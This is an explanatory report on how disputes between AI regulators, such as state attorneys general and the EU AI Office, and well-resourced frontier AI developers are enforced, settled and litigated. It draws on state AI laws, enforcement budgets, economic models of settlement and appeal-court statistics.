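# Settling compliance disputes between AI regulators and developers with greater legal and technical resources

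## The parties, their resources and the ways a dispute can end

A compliance dispute in AI regulation is a disagreement between a regulator and an AI company over whether the company has met a legal duty, or over whether the duty is valid. The regulator may be the European Commission, a national agency or a US state attorney general, who sues on the state's behalf. The company is usually a frontier developer, one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The regulator often has far fewer lawyers and engineers than the company, and it knows much less about the company's systems. The dispute can end in a court ruling, an agreement between the two sides or, at least in principle, arbitration.

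The laws behind these disputes are new. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The three state laws are very similar. Each requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. California and New York count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

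### What each side can spend

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported the state Department of Justice's estimate that enforcing the bill would cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries). The department told the committee it could not absorb the cost.

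That estimate was for a tougher bill than the one that passed. Legislators then moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the final text called the department's costs unknown, but at least in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired enforcement staff. The governor's request was still close to the original figure. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists eight posts and $2.2 million for the department in 2026-27, then $2.1 million a year, with another two posts and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services. The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* accepted both requests unchanged.

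Two other requests in the state's budget papers help show what such a sum buys. The same department requested $1.1 million for a unit of two attorneys, a legal secretary and some consultants to act against illegal online gambling. It expected the unit to litigate one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. At that rate, the SB 53 team might handle two to four lawsuits at once, and probably fewer, since its staff also have to review whistleblower reports. The department asked for considerably more for antitrust work. Eichelberger (2026), writing for the legal news service MLex, reported a request for 16 temporary posts and $4.1 million in 2026-27, rising to 34 posts and $8.6 million a year later.

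The heavier duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the leading developers take in many times that. If a company at that threshold spent one percent of its revenue on legal work, that would come to $5 million a year, more than twice California's $2.2 million budget for enforcing its law against all developers.

The comparison slightly overstates the developer's advantage. The California Department of Justice has 6,093 posts and a budget of $1.3 billion. The SB 53 team makes up about one in 760 of those posts, and an attorney general who cared enough about one case could move people to it. Those people have other cases, though, and the department had already said it had no spare capacity for this one.

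### Money, skill and facts

A regulator can lack technical skill, money for lawyers, or facts that only the developer holds. These shortages need different remedies, and hiring does not fix all of them.

Hiring fixes a shortage of lawyers as long as the legislature keeps funding the posts. That funding can be fragile, as California's consumer-protection cases show. Penalties and settlements go into a special fund that pays for later cases, but the state lent $280 million from the fund to its general budget over two years. The Senate committee's papers project that the fund's balance will fall from $216 million at the end of 2024-25 to $1.9 million in 2026-27. The SB 53 posts are paid for from the general budget, so they avoid this shortfall, but they compete for money with everything else the state funds.

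Technical skill is harder to buy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a law that leaves risk management to the companies, because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while government bodies check their claims. Public bodies have to compete with developers for people who can do that checking. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered a separate bill, SB 69, that would have required the Department of Justice to build its own AI expertise by recruiting and training. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Three people are weak evidence about the labor market, but their moves show that government and developers recruit from the same pool. Consultants and expert witnesses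 can fill part of the gap for the length of a case.

The regulator also lacks facts, and could double its staff and still not know what to look for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU, California and New York rules, along with a US federal bill, treat AI systems that a company uses only in-house. Unlike a public product, an in-house system produces no user complaints, independent research or press coverage for outsiders to follow. California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of in-house risk, by default every three months. The summary does not include the underlying test data, and neither law gives officials a technical means of checking the summary against that data. In the EU, a developer must provide a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market.

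The developer also decides much of what triggers its duties under the California and New York laws. Its own framework determines when it has changed a model enough to owe a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily through February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company owes no new disclosure if each small change falls below its own threshold. Both laws also mention models that a company uses "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word.

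Kwon and Casper argue that regulators face a circular problem because they need information to establish that a company falls under the law, but cannot compel that information until they have established it. The argument fits the federal bill best, since it would let officials demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only from companies they already knew to fall under it. It fits state attorneys general less well, since they have general subpoena powers under other statutes, and it is weaker for models already on sale. New York also makes large developers register, which tells the state who they are but not necessarily which systems they run. Still, officials must specify what they want in a subpoena, and they will not ask about a system they have never heard of.

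Regulators get facts mostly through legal power, and sometimes from an insider. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and that drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing begins. Hiring inspectors would be no use without the legal right to enter. The AI laws contain a few modest counterparts. A developer in California or New York may black out trade secrets in what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years, so the document exists if a court later orders its release. California protects employees who work on safety risk if they report a violation to the attorney general, though legislators removed contractors from that protection before the final vote.

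### Who enforces the four laws

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and Illinois's SB 315 allow only the attorney general to sue. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives its attorney general the power to sue and bars private suits under the act. If a state's attorney general lacks the staff to bring a case, no one else can bring it under these laws. None of the three penalty clauses names a court, so cases go to the ordinary trial courts.

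| Law | Who enforces | Who decides | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | A court, in a civil suit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for registration | A court, in a civil suit; the office itself, after a hearing, on registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failure to register |
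| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general; a state agency for registration | A court, in a civil suit; the agency itself, after a hearing, on registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failure to register |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission, through its AI Office | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

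The European cap rises with a company's turnover, but the American caps do not. Three percent of turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and reaches €300 million at €10 billion. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, and a smaller share for all the others. If an SB 53 suit lasted as long as the gambling cases, the team's budget over those three years would exceed $6 million. Even if the team ran three suits at once, each would cost the state about twice the maximum penalty for a single violation. The total penalty could be higher if a court found many violations, but section 22757.15 has no rule for counting them.

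Legislators chose these low figures deliberately. New York first set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, then lowered them to roughly California's level, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected even to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a fault before facing a penalty.

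An attorney general can act against an AI developer under general consumer law instead of the AI statute, and may well do so. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) reports that New York has widened its consumer law so that the attorney general can now act against "unfair" and "abusive" business practices as well as deceptive ones.

### From the first letter to the last inspection

Most disputes will probably begin with information from outside the regulator, such as an incident report, a whistleblower's account or a news story. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours. Both shorten the limit to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The regulator then sends a request for information. In the United States this is often a letter that the company may lawfully decline to answer. The EU's AI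 Act is stricter, since the Commission can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. The shortage of facts hampers officials most at this stage, because they must decide what to ask for before they have seen anything.

If the letter fails, a US regulator can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. The company can ask a court to narrow it by arguing that it is too broad or would expose trade secrets, and this dispute can take months before anyone has alleged a violation. Money starts to matter at this stage. Technical skill does too, because the company may reply with test logs and training records that a lawyer cannot interpret alone.

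The regulator's next step is to make a formal accusation, and the procedure differs between the US and the EU. A state attorney general files a complaint in court and generally carries the burden of proof, which means losing on any disputed fact that the state can't prove. The state laws make that burden heavier because a false statement about risk is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Part of the case therefore becomes an argument about what the company's staff knew and believed. In the EU, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, hears the reply and then adopts a decision itself, which the company must go to court to overturn.

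At any point the two sides may settle, which means they agree to end the dispute without a ruling on who was right. A settlement usually combines a payment with promises about future conduct. In one ordinary consumer case that Orrick describes, the Hyatt hotel chain agreed to pay Texas $1.25 million and to show its mandatory fees up front. If a court adopts the agreement as its own order, it becomes a consent decree, and a company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt of court. If no court has adopted the agreement, the regulator would usually have to file a new lawsuit over a breach. Similarly, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can make a developer's commitments on a systemic risk binding by decision and close the matter. All three shortages affect settlement talks. Officials who have not seen the key documents cannot judge what their case is worth, and a team with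 room for only a few lawsuits has a reason to accept an early offer.

If the parties don't settle, a court or an arbitrator can decide the dispute. A court judgment is a public ruling on the facts and the law, and it can guide later cases. Arbitration ends in a binding decision, called an award, by one or more private adjudicators whom the parties have agreed to accept or a law prescribes. None of the four AI laws sends penalty disputes to arbitration, so the regulator and the developer would have to agree to it, or a legislature would have to provide for it. A trial is the most expensive stage, and both sides need expert witnesses who can explain to a judge with no training in the subject how a model behaves.

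The loser can appeal, and the standard of review determines how closely the higher court re-examines the decision. American appeal courts generally accept the trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but decide questions of law afresh. In the EU, judges can cancel, reduce or increase fines under the AI Act. An appeal rests mostly on the existing record, so a lack of facts matters less than it did at the start of the dispute, and the main burdens are legal fees and delay.

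If a dispute ends with promises about the company's conduct, somebody must check that the company keeps them, perhaps for years. The regulator's lack of information and expertise is as much a problem here as it was during the dispute. Some settlements therefore make the company pay for a technical monitor, meaning an independent expert or committee that does the checking.

### When the developer sues first

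A developer or its trade association can sue before the regulator accuses the developer of anything, asking a court to declare a law invalid and to bar the regulator from enforcing it while the case is pending. In the United States, the usual arguments against a state law are that it compels speech, that it burdens trade between states, or that federal law overrides it. Federal override of state AI laws is already politically contested. Orrick reports that 24 state attorneys general wrote to the Federal Communications Commission to oppose an inquiry that could be a step toward it.

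In such a suit, the regulator is the defendant and can lose the whole statute instead of a single case, so it can hardly economize on its defense. Money for lawyers matters more, and the developer's private knowledge matters less because the argument is mainly about the law's wording and effects. Vague terms that leave a developer room to argue in an ordinary case, like the undefined "extensively", can also become grounds for attacking the law itself. New York's act includes the standard provision that if a court strikes down one clause, the others stay in force.

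## What models of litigation predict when one side can spend more

A small enforcement budget matters long before trial, because both sides bargain based on what they expect a court to do. Economists have modeled this bargaining since the 1970s. The examples below use invented numbers, so they cannot predict how often a regulator will lose, but they help show which shortages hurt a regulator most and under what conditions money would matter less.

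### The settlement range

Suppose a state sues a developer for an award J. The state puts its chance of winning at P and expects a trial to cost it C. A trial is worth P × J − C to the state, and it will refuse any lower offer. The developer will pay at most the expected award, based on its own estimate of the odds, plus its legal bill, because a trial would cost it both. *AI and the law* (2024), which uses these formulas to study how AI might change private lawsuits, calls the interval between the two figures the settlement range.

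If the award is 100, the odds are even and a trial costs each side 25, the state will accept anything above 25 and the developer will pay anything up to 75. The amount they settle on within that range depends on how well each side bargains. The range disappears if they disagree enough about the odds. If the state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the developer thinks the state has a 20% chance, the state wants at least 55 and the developer will pay at most 45, so they go to trial.

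One lawsuit under California's SB 53 could cost the state about twice the maximum fine for a single violation. If the award is 1 and the cost is 2, the formula gives a trial a value of −1 to the state, even if the state is certain to win. On money alone, the state would do better to drop the case, and a developer that knows this has no reason to pay. The threat to sue is then credible only if the state has something else to gain, such as fines for a large number of violations, a court order or a precedent.

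### When money changes the odds

The formulas above take the odds of winning as given. A side that hires better experts and more lawyers presumably improves its odds, so contest models make the chance of winning depend on what both sides spend. Economists developed these models to study rent-seeking, which means spending money to capture a gain, such as a monopoly, without creating anything. Gordon Tullock published the standard version in 1980.

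Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* models a lawsuit as a contest. Each side spends money to produce arguments, and each further argument costs more to find. The judge weighs both sets of arguments and the merits, but is also swayed by random factors such as personal background. If the merits are evenly balanced, then under one particular choice of the model's functions the plaintiff's chance of winning is x/(x+y), where x is the plaintiff's spending and y the defendant's.

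If a state sues a developer for 100 under this rule and neither has a spending limit, each keeps spending until one more unit of money improves its expected result by only one unit. Each therefore spends 25, which gives even odds and the same range of 25 to 75 as in the earlier example.

Now suppose the state can spend only 2. If the developer spends y, the award it expects to pay plus its legal bill is 200/(2+y) + y. This total is lowest when 2 + y equals the square root of 200, or about 14, so the developer spends about 12. The state then wins 14% of the time. It will settle for as little as 12, and the developer will pay up to 26.

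| Situation | State spends | Developer spends | State's chance of winning | Settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 to 75 |
| State limited to 2 | 2 | 12 | 14% | 12 to 26 |
| State limited to 10 | 10 | 22 | 32% | 22 to 53 |
| State limited to 2, but its effort counts fourfold | 2 | 20 | 28% | 26 to 49 |
| State limited to 2, and spending matters less | 2 | 11 | 30% | 28 to 41 |

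The developer spends 12 because a thirteenth unit would save it less than one unit, and it would spend the same if it were ten times richer. Once it can afford 12, only the state's shortage affects the result. That shortage halves the developer's legal bill and also reduces the likely award.

As long as the state spends its whole budget, its chance of winning equals √(budget/stake). Raising fines, a common proposal, therefore lowers that chance if the budget stays the same. With a budget of 2, if the stake rises from 100 to 400, the developer spends more on its defense and the state's chance falls from 14% to 7%. The expected award doubles, even though the fine has quadrupled.

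Under the same formula, pooling budgets may not raise the chance of winning. If five states with budgets of 2 each combine five claims of 100, they have 10 to spend on a stake of 500, and their chance is still 14%. In *Settlement and Trial*, a survey of this literature, Daughety and Reinganum (2014) note that joint cases can help in other ways, by revealing a pattern of conduct and by lowering each plaintiff's costs. They add that a defendant can respond by settling with a few members of the group, which raises costs for each of the others until they give up. The group can protect itself by agreeing in advance that nobody settles unless everybody does.

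In Katz's model, extra spending by the favorite leads the weaker side to spend less, while extra spending by the weaker side leads the favorite to spend more. In the table, when the state's budget rises from 2 to 10, the developer adds more than 9 to its own, but the state's chance of winning still more than doubles. In the model, the opponent's reaction can reduce the benefit of extra spending but never eliminate it, and a party with higher legal costs always has a lower chance of winning. This supports the legal scholar Marc Galanter's argument that parties who go to court often have an advantage over those who rarely do.

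The fourth row of the table changes a legal rule but not the budget. Katz's model has a term for the merits that multiplies the favored side's effort, and he notes that it can also represent the standard of proof. If the state's spending counts fourfold, as it might under a lighter burden of proof, a state with a budget of 2 gets a range of 26 to 49. The midpoint is about 37, the same as for a state with a budget of 10 and no multiplier. The factor of four is arbitrary, but the comparison shows that a rule change can substitute for a good deal of money.

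However, a burden of proof designed for a suit against the largest developers could be harsh on a small company that can't outspend the state. Between two sides with no spending limits, the same fourfold weight would give the state an 80% chance of winning and move the range to between 64 and 96.

How much a spending advantage matters depends on how far effort decides a case compared with the facts. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) model success as depending on both the defendant's true fault and the two sides' efforts. They call an outcome just if the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault, and find that this depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. In *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game*, Farmer and Pecorino (1999) similarly find that whether the loser should pay the winner's legal fees depends on the parameter that describes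 how spending turns into success.

The last row of the table replaces each side's spending with its square root, which reduces the developer's benefit from outspending the state. In that row, a state limited to 2 wins 30% of the time. Spending probably matters much more in some AI compliance disputes than in others. A large legal team can do little to change the dates that determine whether a company sent an incident report within 15 days. It can help much more when rival experts dispute whether the company's statement about a risk was reasonable in the circumstances.

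### Bargaining when the developer knows more

In a contest model with shared knowledge, both sides agree on the odds and should always settle, even if the terms are poor for the weaker side. Private information can prevent settlement. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) models a dispute in which one side knows more than the other about how a trial would go. In the version that Daughety and Reinganum describe, a defendant knows how likely it is to lose and the plaintiff does not. The plaintiff demands a sum. Defendants who expect to lose accept it, while those with strong cases refuse and go to trial. Economists call this screening because the demand separates the two groups of defendants.

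Suppose the award is 100 and a trial costs the developer 5. Half of all developers would lose with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.4, and the state can't tell which kind it faces. The worse offender would pay up to 85 to avoid a trial, and the milder one up to 45, so the state's sensible demands are 85 and 45. If it asks for 85, the worse offender pays and the milder one goes to trial, where the state can expect 40 minus its own costs. If it asks for 45, both kinds pay.

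When a trial costs the state 5, demanding 85 brings in an average of 60, which is more than the 45 it would get by asking everyone for 45. When a trial costs it 38, demanding 85 brings in an average of only 43.5, so the state does better to ask everyone for 45. The switch happens once the state's trial costs pass 35. The worse offender then pays 40 less, only because trials are expensive for the state.

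The state's trial costs can be that large even when its lawyers' salaries are modest. An office that can run only two to four lawsuits at once has to leave other cases alone when it goes to trial, and its trial costs include whatever those cases would have brought in.

When each developer settles for 45, a developer gains nothing by being the milder offender. *A Model of Welfare-Reducing Settlement* similarly finds that defendants who know how much harm they did can pay the same settlement for different amounts of harm, which works like a cap on damages and deters too little. The argument against settling is weakened, however, by a point in Shavell (2026), *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*: settlement also makes suing more worthwhile, so plaintiffs bring more cases. In the example, a state with trial costs of 38 would make an average of 22 by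 trying every case and 45 by settling them all. If it refused to settle, it might bring far fewer cases.

Information is worth more to a poor regulator than to a rich one. If the state knew which kind of developer it faced, it could ask the worse one for 85 and the milder one for 45, and collect an average of 65 without any trials. That is 5 more than the state with cheap trials gets from screening, and 20 more than the state with expensive trials gets from its flat demand. For an office that can't afford many trials, using a power to inspect or demand documents may therefore be the best way to spend its budget, provided that doing so is cheap.

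Models of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, mostly support this. In a model by Joel Sobel, described by Daughety and Reinganum, the defendant must reveal its private information if the plaintiff rejects its first offer. This requirement always makes a trial less likely, and it helps the plaintiff and hurts the defendant. A model by Joel Schrag is less encouraging because it treats discovery as work that the plaintiff needs a reason to do. A negligent defendant makes the same offer as an innocent one, because an offer that revealed its negligence would prompt a more aggressive search. This suggests that an AI regulator would learn little about a developer's guilt from its opening offer.

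The state's threat to go to trial must also be believable. Suppose a trial would cost it 42. If it asked for 85 and a developer refused, it would conclude that it was facing the milder offender and that a trial would bring in only 40, so it would drop the case. The worse offender, foreseeing this, would refuse too. *Credible Pretrial Negotiation* (Nalebuff, 1987) finds that a plaintiff can weaken its own threat by asking for too little and has to ask for more to keep the threat credible. Only defendants with very strong cases would refuse a low demand, so a refusal would convince the plaintiff that a trial wasn't worth the cost.

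Hiring outside lawyers on a contingency fee, meaning a share of the winnings, solves the budget problem but can bring back the low demand. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Alison Watts in which the lawyer is better than the client at finding evidence, but receives only part of any award and pays all the costs of a trial. This lawyer asks for less and settles more often than the client would like. With the figures above, a lawyer who keeps one third would lower the demand from 85 to 45 once a trial cost more than about 12, while the state, bargaining for itself, would do so only once a trial cost more than 35.

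The assumption that the developer knows its chances of winning may be wrong. Gong and McAfee observe in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules* that in complex civil cases, such as those under merger law, even the defendant often doesn't know whether it has done anything illegal. In their model, each side gets a private hint about the strength of its case before they bargain, and both choose how much to spend if they go to trial. A trial happens only when both hints are favorable. This seems closer to an AI dispute under a new statute, where the developer knows its own test results but can only guess how a judge will read a word like "extensively".

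### Which disputes reach trial

Bargaining removes some kinds of case before they reach a judge, which affects how to interpret a regulator's record in court. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) represents each dispute as a point on a line, placed according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the law. The legal standard is a threshold on that line, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond it. Both sides know where the threshold is, but each estimates the case's position with some error.

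Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, show why close cases are more likely than clear ones to go to trial. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the legal standard, it estimates a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant's view of the case is one standard deviation more favorable to itself, it puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. That 34-point gap can easily be enough to rule out a settlement. When the case lies well to the defendant's side of the standard, the same amount of disagreement gives estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of only 2.1 points.

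Priest and Klein inferred that as both sides get better at judging cases, the few remaining trials cluster around the legal standard, and plaintiffs win about half of them whatever that standard is. If the defendant has more at stake than the plaintiff, the plaintiff wins less than half. Klerman and Lee conclude that the basic idea that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes has held up well. The 50% prediction has held up less well because it requires almost every case to settle. Priest and Klein put the US settlement rate at 99% because only 1% of cases went to trial, but later research puts it at around two thirds, because many cases end when a judge rules on a motion.

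Private information produces a different kind of selection, in which the better-informed side wins more of the trials. In the example above, the state with low trial costs tries only the milder offenders and wins 40% of its trials, though it would win 60% if it tried everyone. The state with high trial costs settles every case, so it has no trial record. A regulator that wins only 40% of its trials could therefore be the stronger of two with identical cases. Klerman and Lee report a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello that fits this pattern. Independent experts reviewed medical malpractice files, and the claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the others.

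Trial results can still be useful. Klerman and Lee show that even Priest and Klein's model allows some inferences from them when the settlement rate is well below 100%. They cite a study of US employment discrimination cases, which found that plaintiffs won less often in recessions, when workers who struggle to find new jobs may bring weaker claims. A similar approach might work for AI laws, for example comparing one attorney general's results before and after a change in the burden of proof.

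### When a court can rely on the parties' evidence

The models described so far explain little about how a judge learns the truth. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can trust evidence from people who care about the outcome. In its model the evidence is verifiable, meaning a party can hide it but can't fake it. If the decision-maker knows which facts matter and what the party wants, evidence from one party can be enough. A developer with decent test results has a reason to show them if the judge would otherwise assume they were terrible.

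A judge with no background in AI may not know what evidence is missing. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between parties generally doesn't make up for this, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The interests of a regulator and a developer in a lawsuit seem opposed enough, since each has a reason to expose what the other leaves out.

To do so, however, it must know what the other side has left out. A regulator that has never heard of an in-house system can't tell the judge that the system's safety tests are missing. Record-keeping duties help because, if the law requires a developer to keep a document, the judge can notice when it is missing and draw a conclusion from that.

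Evidence about AI models is also less reliable than the theory requires. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can test a model only from the outside, on a limited sample of inputs. A model that fails on one sample may pass on another, so a regulator with the burden of proof has to pay for enough tests to rule out chance as the cause of a failure. A provider might also switch at random between two models that each break the rules, and pass on the combined results. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can deter all violators without shutting out any compliant provider only if the rules count every such mixture as a violation too. A checklist of several requirements usually does not meet this condition.

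A regulator may struggle to get the missing facts from a developer's competitors, even though they have the expertise it lacks. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who must decide whether to approve an innovation and depends on the firms developing it for information. In the model, competition between the firms makes it harder for the regulator to extract what they know.

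### Stakes other than the fine

The examples so far assume that the state gains exactly what the developer loses. But a developer may fear bad publicity or a lost contract much more than the fine. Suppose the state has 2 to spend and would still gain 100 by winning, but losing would cost the developer 400. The developer would then spend about 26 on its defense, and the state's chance of winning would fall to 7%. The state would accept as little as 5 to settle, and the developer would pay up to 55. A developer with more to lose is therefore harder to beat in court but may pay more to settle. Whether the state gets any of that extra money depends on how well it bargains and whether it realizes how worried the developer is.

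A developer that fears publicity will also want to keep the terms confidential. Daughety and Reinganum discuss how a confidential settlement with the first plaintiff can deprive others of information that would have encouraged them to sue or helped them win. A state that agreed to secrecy in return for a larger payment would be withholding information that other regulators need.

The state's stake may also be larger than the fine, because a ruling can settle what the law means in later cases. If the state is already spending its whole budget, a larger stake doesn't improve its odds of winning and only makes it less willing to settle. Under the x/(x+y) rule, the settlement range disappears once a win is worth more than twice as much to the state as it costs the developer, however small the state's budget is. At that threshold, with a state budget of 2 and a win worth 200, the state's minimum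 and the developer's maximum are both about 26. The range may reopen if the developer also cares about later cases, because its stake then rises.

*Why Go to Court?* (McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai, 2014) shows that going to trial can make sense even when both sides know all the facts and agree on the odds. In its model, two parties dispute an asset that yields 100 per period. Preparing a case costs each of them 30, and going to court costs another 20. A settlement covers only the current period, so they have to prepare again for the next, while a court ruling is permanent. With even odds, the parties settle if they care only about the present. If they value each period at three quarters of the one before, avoiding future preparation costs is worth 90 to each of them, and they go to court. Laboratory subjects also chose trial more often when the dispute had longer to run.

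A regulator and a frontier developer are in much the same position. They will probably have more disputes under the same statute, and an appeal court's interpretation of one vague term could prevent several of them. But the model assumes that both sides can pay for the first case, and a small enforcement team may be unable to.

Some disputes are mainly about an order to change or withdraw a product, not about money. Shavell (1992), in *Suit Versus Settlement When Parties Seek Nonmonetary Judgements*, shows that in such cases the parties may fail to settle even if they agree on the odds of winning. His example is child custody, where neither parent may be willing to give up the chance of winning for any sum the other could pay. A regulator that believes a model is dangerous is in a similar position, because a larger fine would not make the model safer. It can instead bargain over the developer's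 conduct, such as delaying a release, running further tests or letting an outside expert inspect the system.

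## What court and enforcement statistics show

Models of litigation predict that the side that can spend more has an advantage. In court records, stronger parties do tend to win more often, but the most successful litigants are usually governments, even against businesses. Settlement figures are less encouraging for regulators, because agencies often settle with large companies for much less than they first claimed.

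### Why experienced litigants should win

Marc Galanter set out the classic explanation in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), an essay he described as speculative. He distinguished one-shotters, such as accident victims, who seldom go to court, from repeat players, such as insurance companies, which fight many similar cases. His ideal repeat player expects more cases of the same kind, has little at stake in any one of them and has the resources to plan for the long run.

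A party that litigates often knows the procedure before a dispute begins, so it can draft the contract or build the record that will matter later. It spreads the cost of specialists over many cases and gets to know court officials. It can risk a heavy loss in one case if the same strategy brings better results over a hundred, while a party with only one case and a lot at stake tends to avoid risk. It also has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats more believable.

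Repeat players can also influence the rules, both by lobbying and by choosing which cases reach a judgment. They settle the cases that would probably set a bad precedent for them and fight the ones likely to set a good one. A one-shotter has no reason to refuse a settlement for the sake of later cases, so over time the precedents come to favor the repeat player, even if every judge is impartial. The US government is one of Galanter's examples. The Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, approved appeals in about a tenth of the cases the government had lost and could have appealed, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

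In an AI compliance dispute, the developer may be the stronger repeat player. An attorney general's office routinely sues companies, but the AI statutes are new to its lawyers. A leading developer has similar duties in several states and the EU, and has little at stake in any one fine. It could pay generously to settle the case most likely to give a word like "extensively" a broad meaning, and go to trial over a minor paperwork error. But the regulator cares about precedent too, so it can refuse to settle. Galanter assumed that settlements set no precedent, and he noted that this is less true where claimants' lawyers share information, as attorneys general often do.

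### Who wins in appeal courts

Appeal courts usually uphold the decision under appeal, so a party that mostly defends appeals will look successful whatever its strengths. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) accounted for this by calculating each party's "net advantage", the share of its own appeals that it wins minus the share that its opponents win when they appeal against it.

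Wheeler and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,904 cases decided by the supreme courts of 16 US states between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8% of theirs. This net advantage of about 5 percentage points is modest, and much smaller than one might expect from the contest models.

The gaps were wider in the federal courts. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) analyzed a random sample of published decisions by the US courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. The federal government won 51.3% of its appeals and its opponents won 25.7% of theirs, a net advantage of 25.6 points. Against businesses, the net advantage was 21.9 points for the federal government and 21.2 points for state and local governments. About a third of the state and local cases against businesses concerned economic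 regulation, the category closest to an AI compliance dispute.

Songer and colleagues ranked appellants by strength, from individuals through businesses and state governments to the federal government. Each step up the ranking raised the odds of winning an appeal by 39%, even after they controlled for criminal cases and for the political party behind the judges' appointments.

The table combines their results with figures they collected from earlier studies. Each number is a net advantage in percentage points against all opponents.

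| Court | National government | State or provincial government | Big business | Other business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | No figure | +11.8 (with large cities) | +6.4 | +3.1 (all business organizations) |
| US courts of appeals, 1925–1988 | +25.6 | +15.6 (with local government) | No separate figure | −2.8 (all businesses) |
| US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | +35.9 | +11.2 | −19.3 | −11.9 |
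| Supreme Court of Canada | +20.4 | +3.7 | +15.0 | −5.9 |

The Canadian figures, from a study by McCormick, should worry a small regulator most. Big businesses came within about 5 points of the federal government and were well ahead of the provinces. This may be partly because big companies faced weaker opponents, since the figure covers all their cases. In England, Atkins found that governments had a 25-point advantage over companies in the Court of Appeal, and companies had a 14-point advantage over individuals. Songer and colleagues mention early studies in India and South Africa with a similar pattern.

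Studies of two supreme courts found that litigants with greater resources did not consistently do better. In the Philippines, Haynie found that individuals did better than either governments or businesses, and suggested that courts in developing countries may side with poorer people to build public support. In the US Supreme Court, Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992), in *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties*, found that success depended heavily on the justices' politics, with the poor doing better before liberal courts and business before conservative ones. Brace and Hall, in *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, studied all 6,750 state supreme court decisions of 1996 and likewise found that the context in which a court works strongly shaped outcomes.

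Japan's government does better still, with a yearly success rate of roughly 75% to 95% when sued, according to a draft paper by Ramseyer and Rasmusen on Japanese tax cases. Some people in Japan suspect that the government manipulates the courts, where lower-court judges are career civil servants. A rate near 75% is less remarkable, because the US federal government won 74% of the appeals it defended in the sample by Songer and colleagues.

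### How well the figures fit a regulator facing a giant company

Court opinions rarely mention how rich a party is, so the researchers sorted parties by type instead of measuring budgets. They assumed that governments are usually stronger than businesses, mainly because governments go to court more often and have more experience there. Songer and colleagues checked 50 businesses and found that 24 had appeared in the same courts in the previous five years, so the "business" category includes both experienced litigants and beginners.

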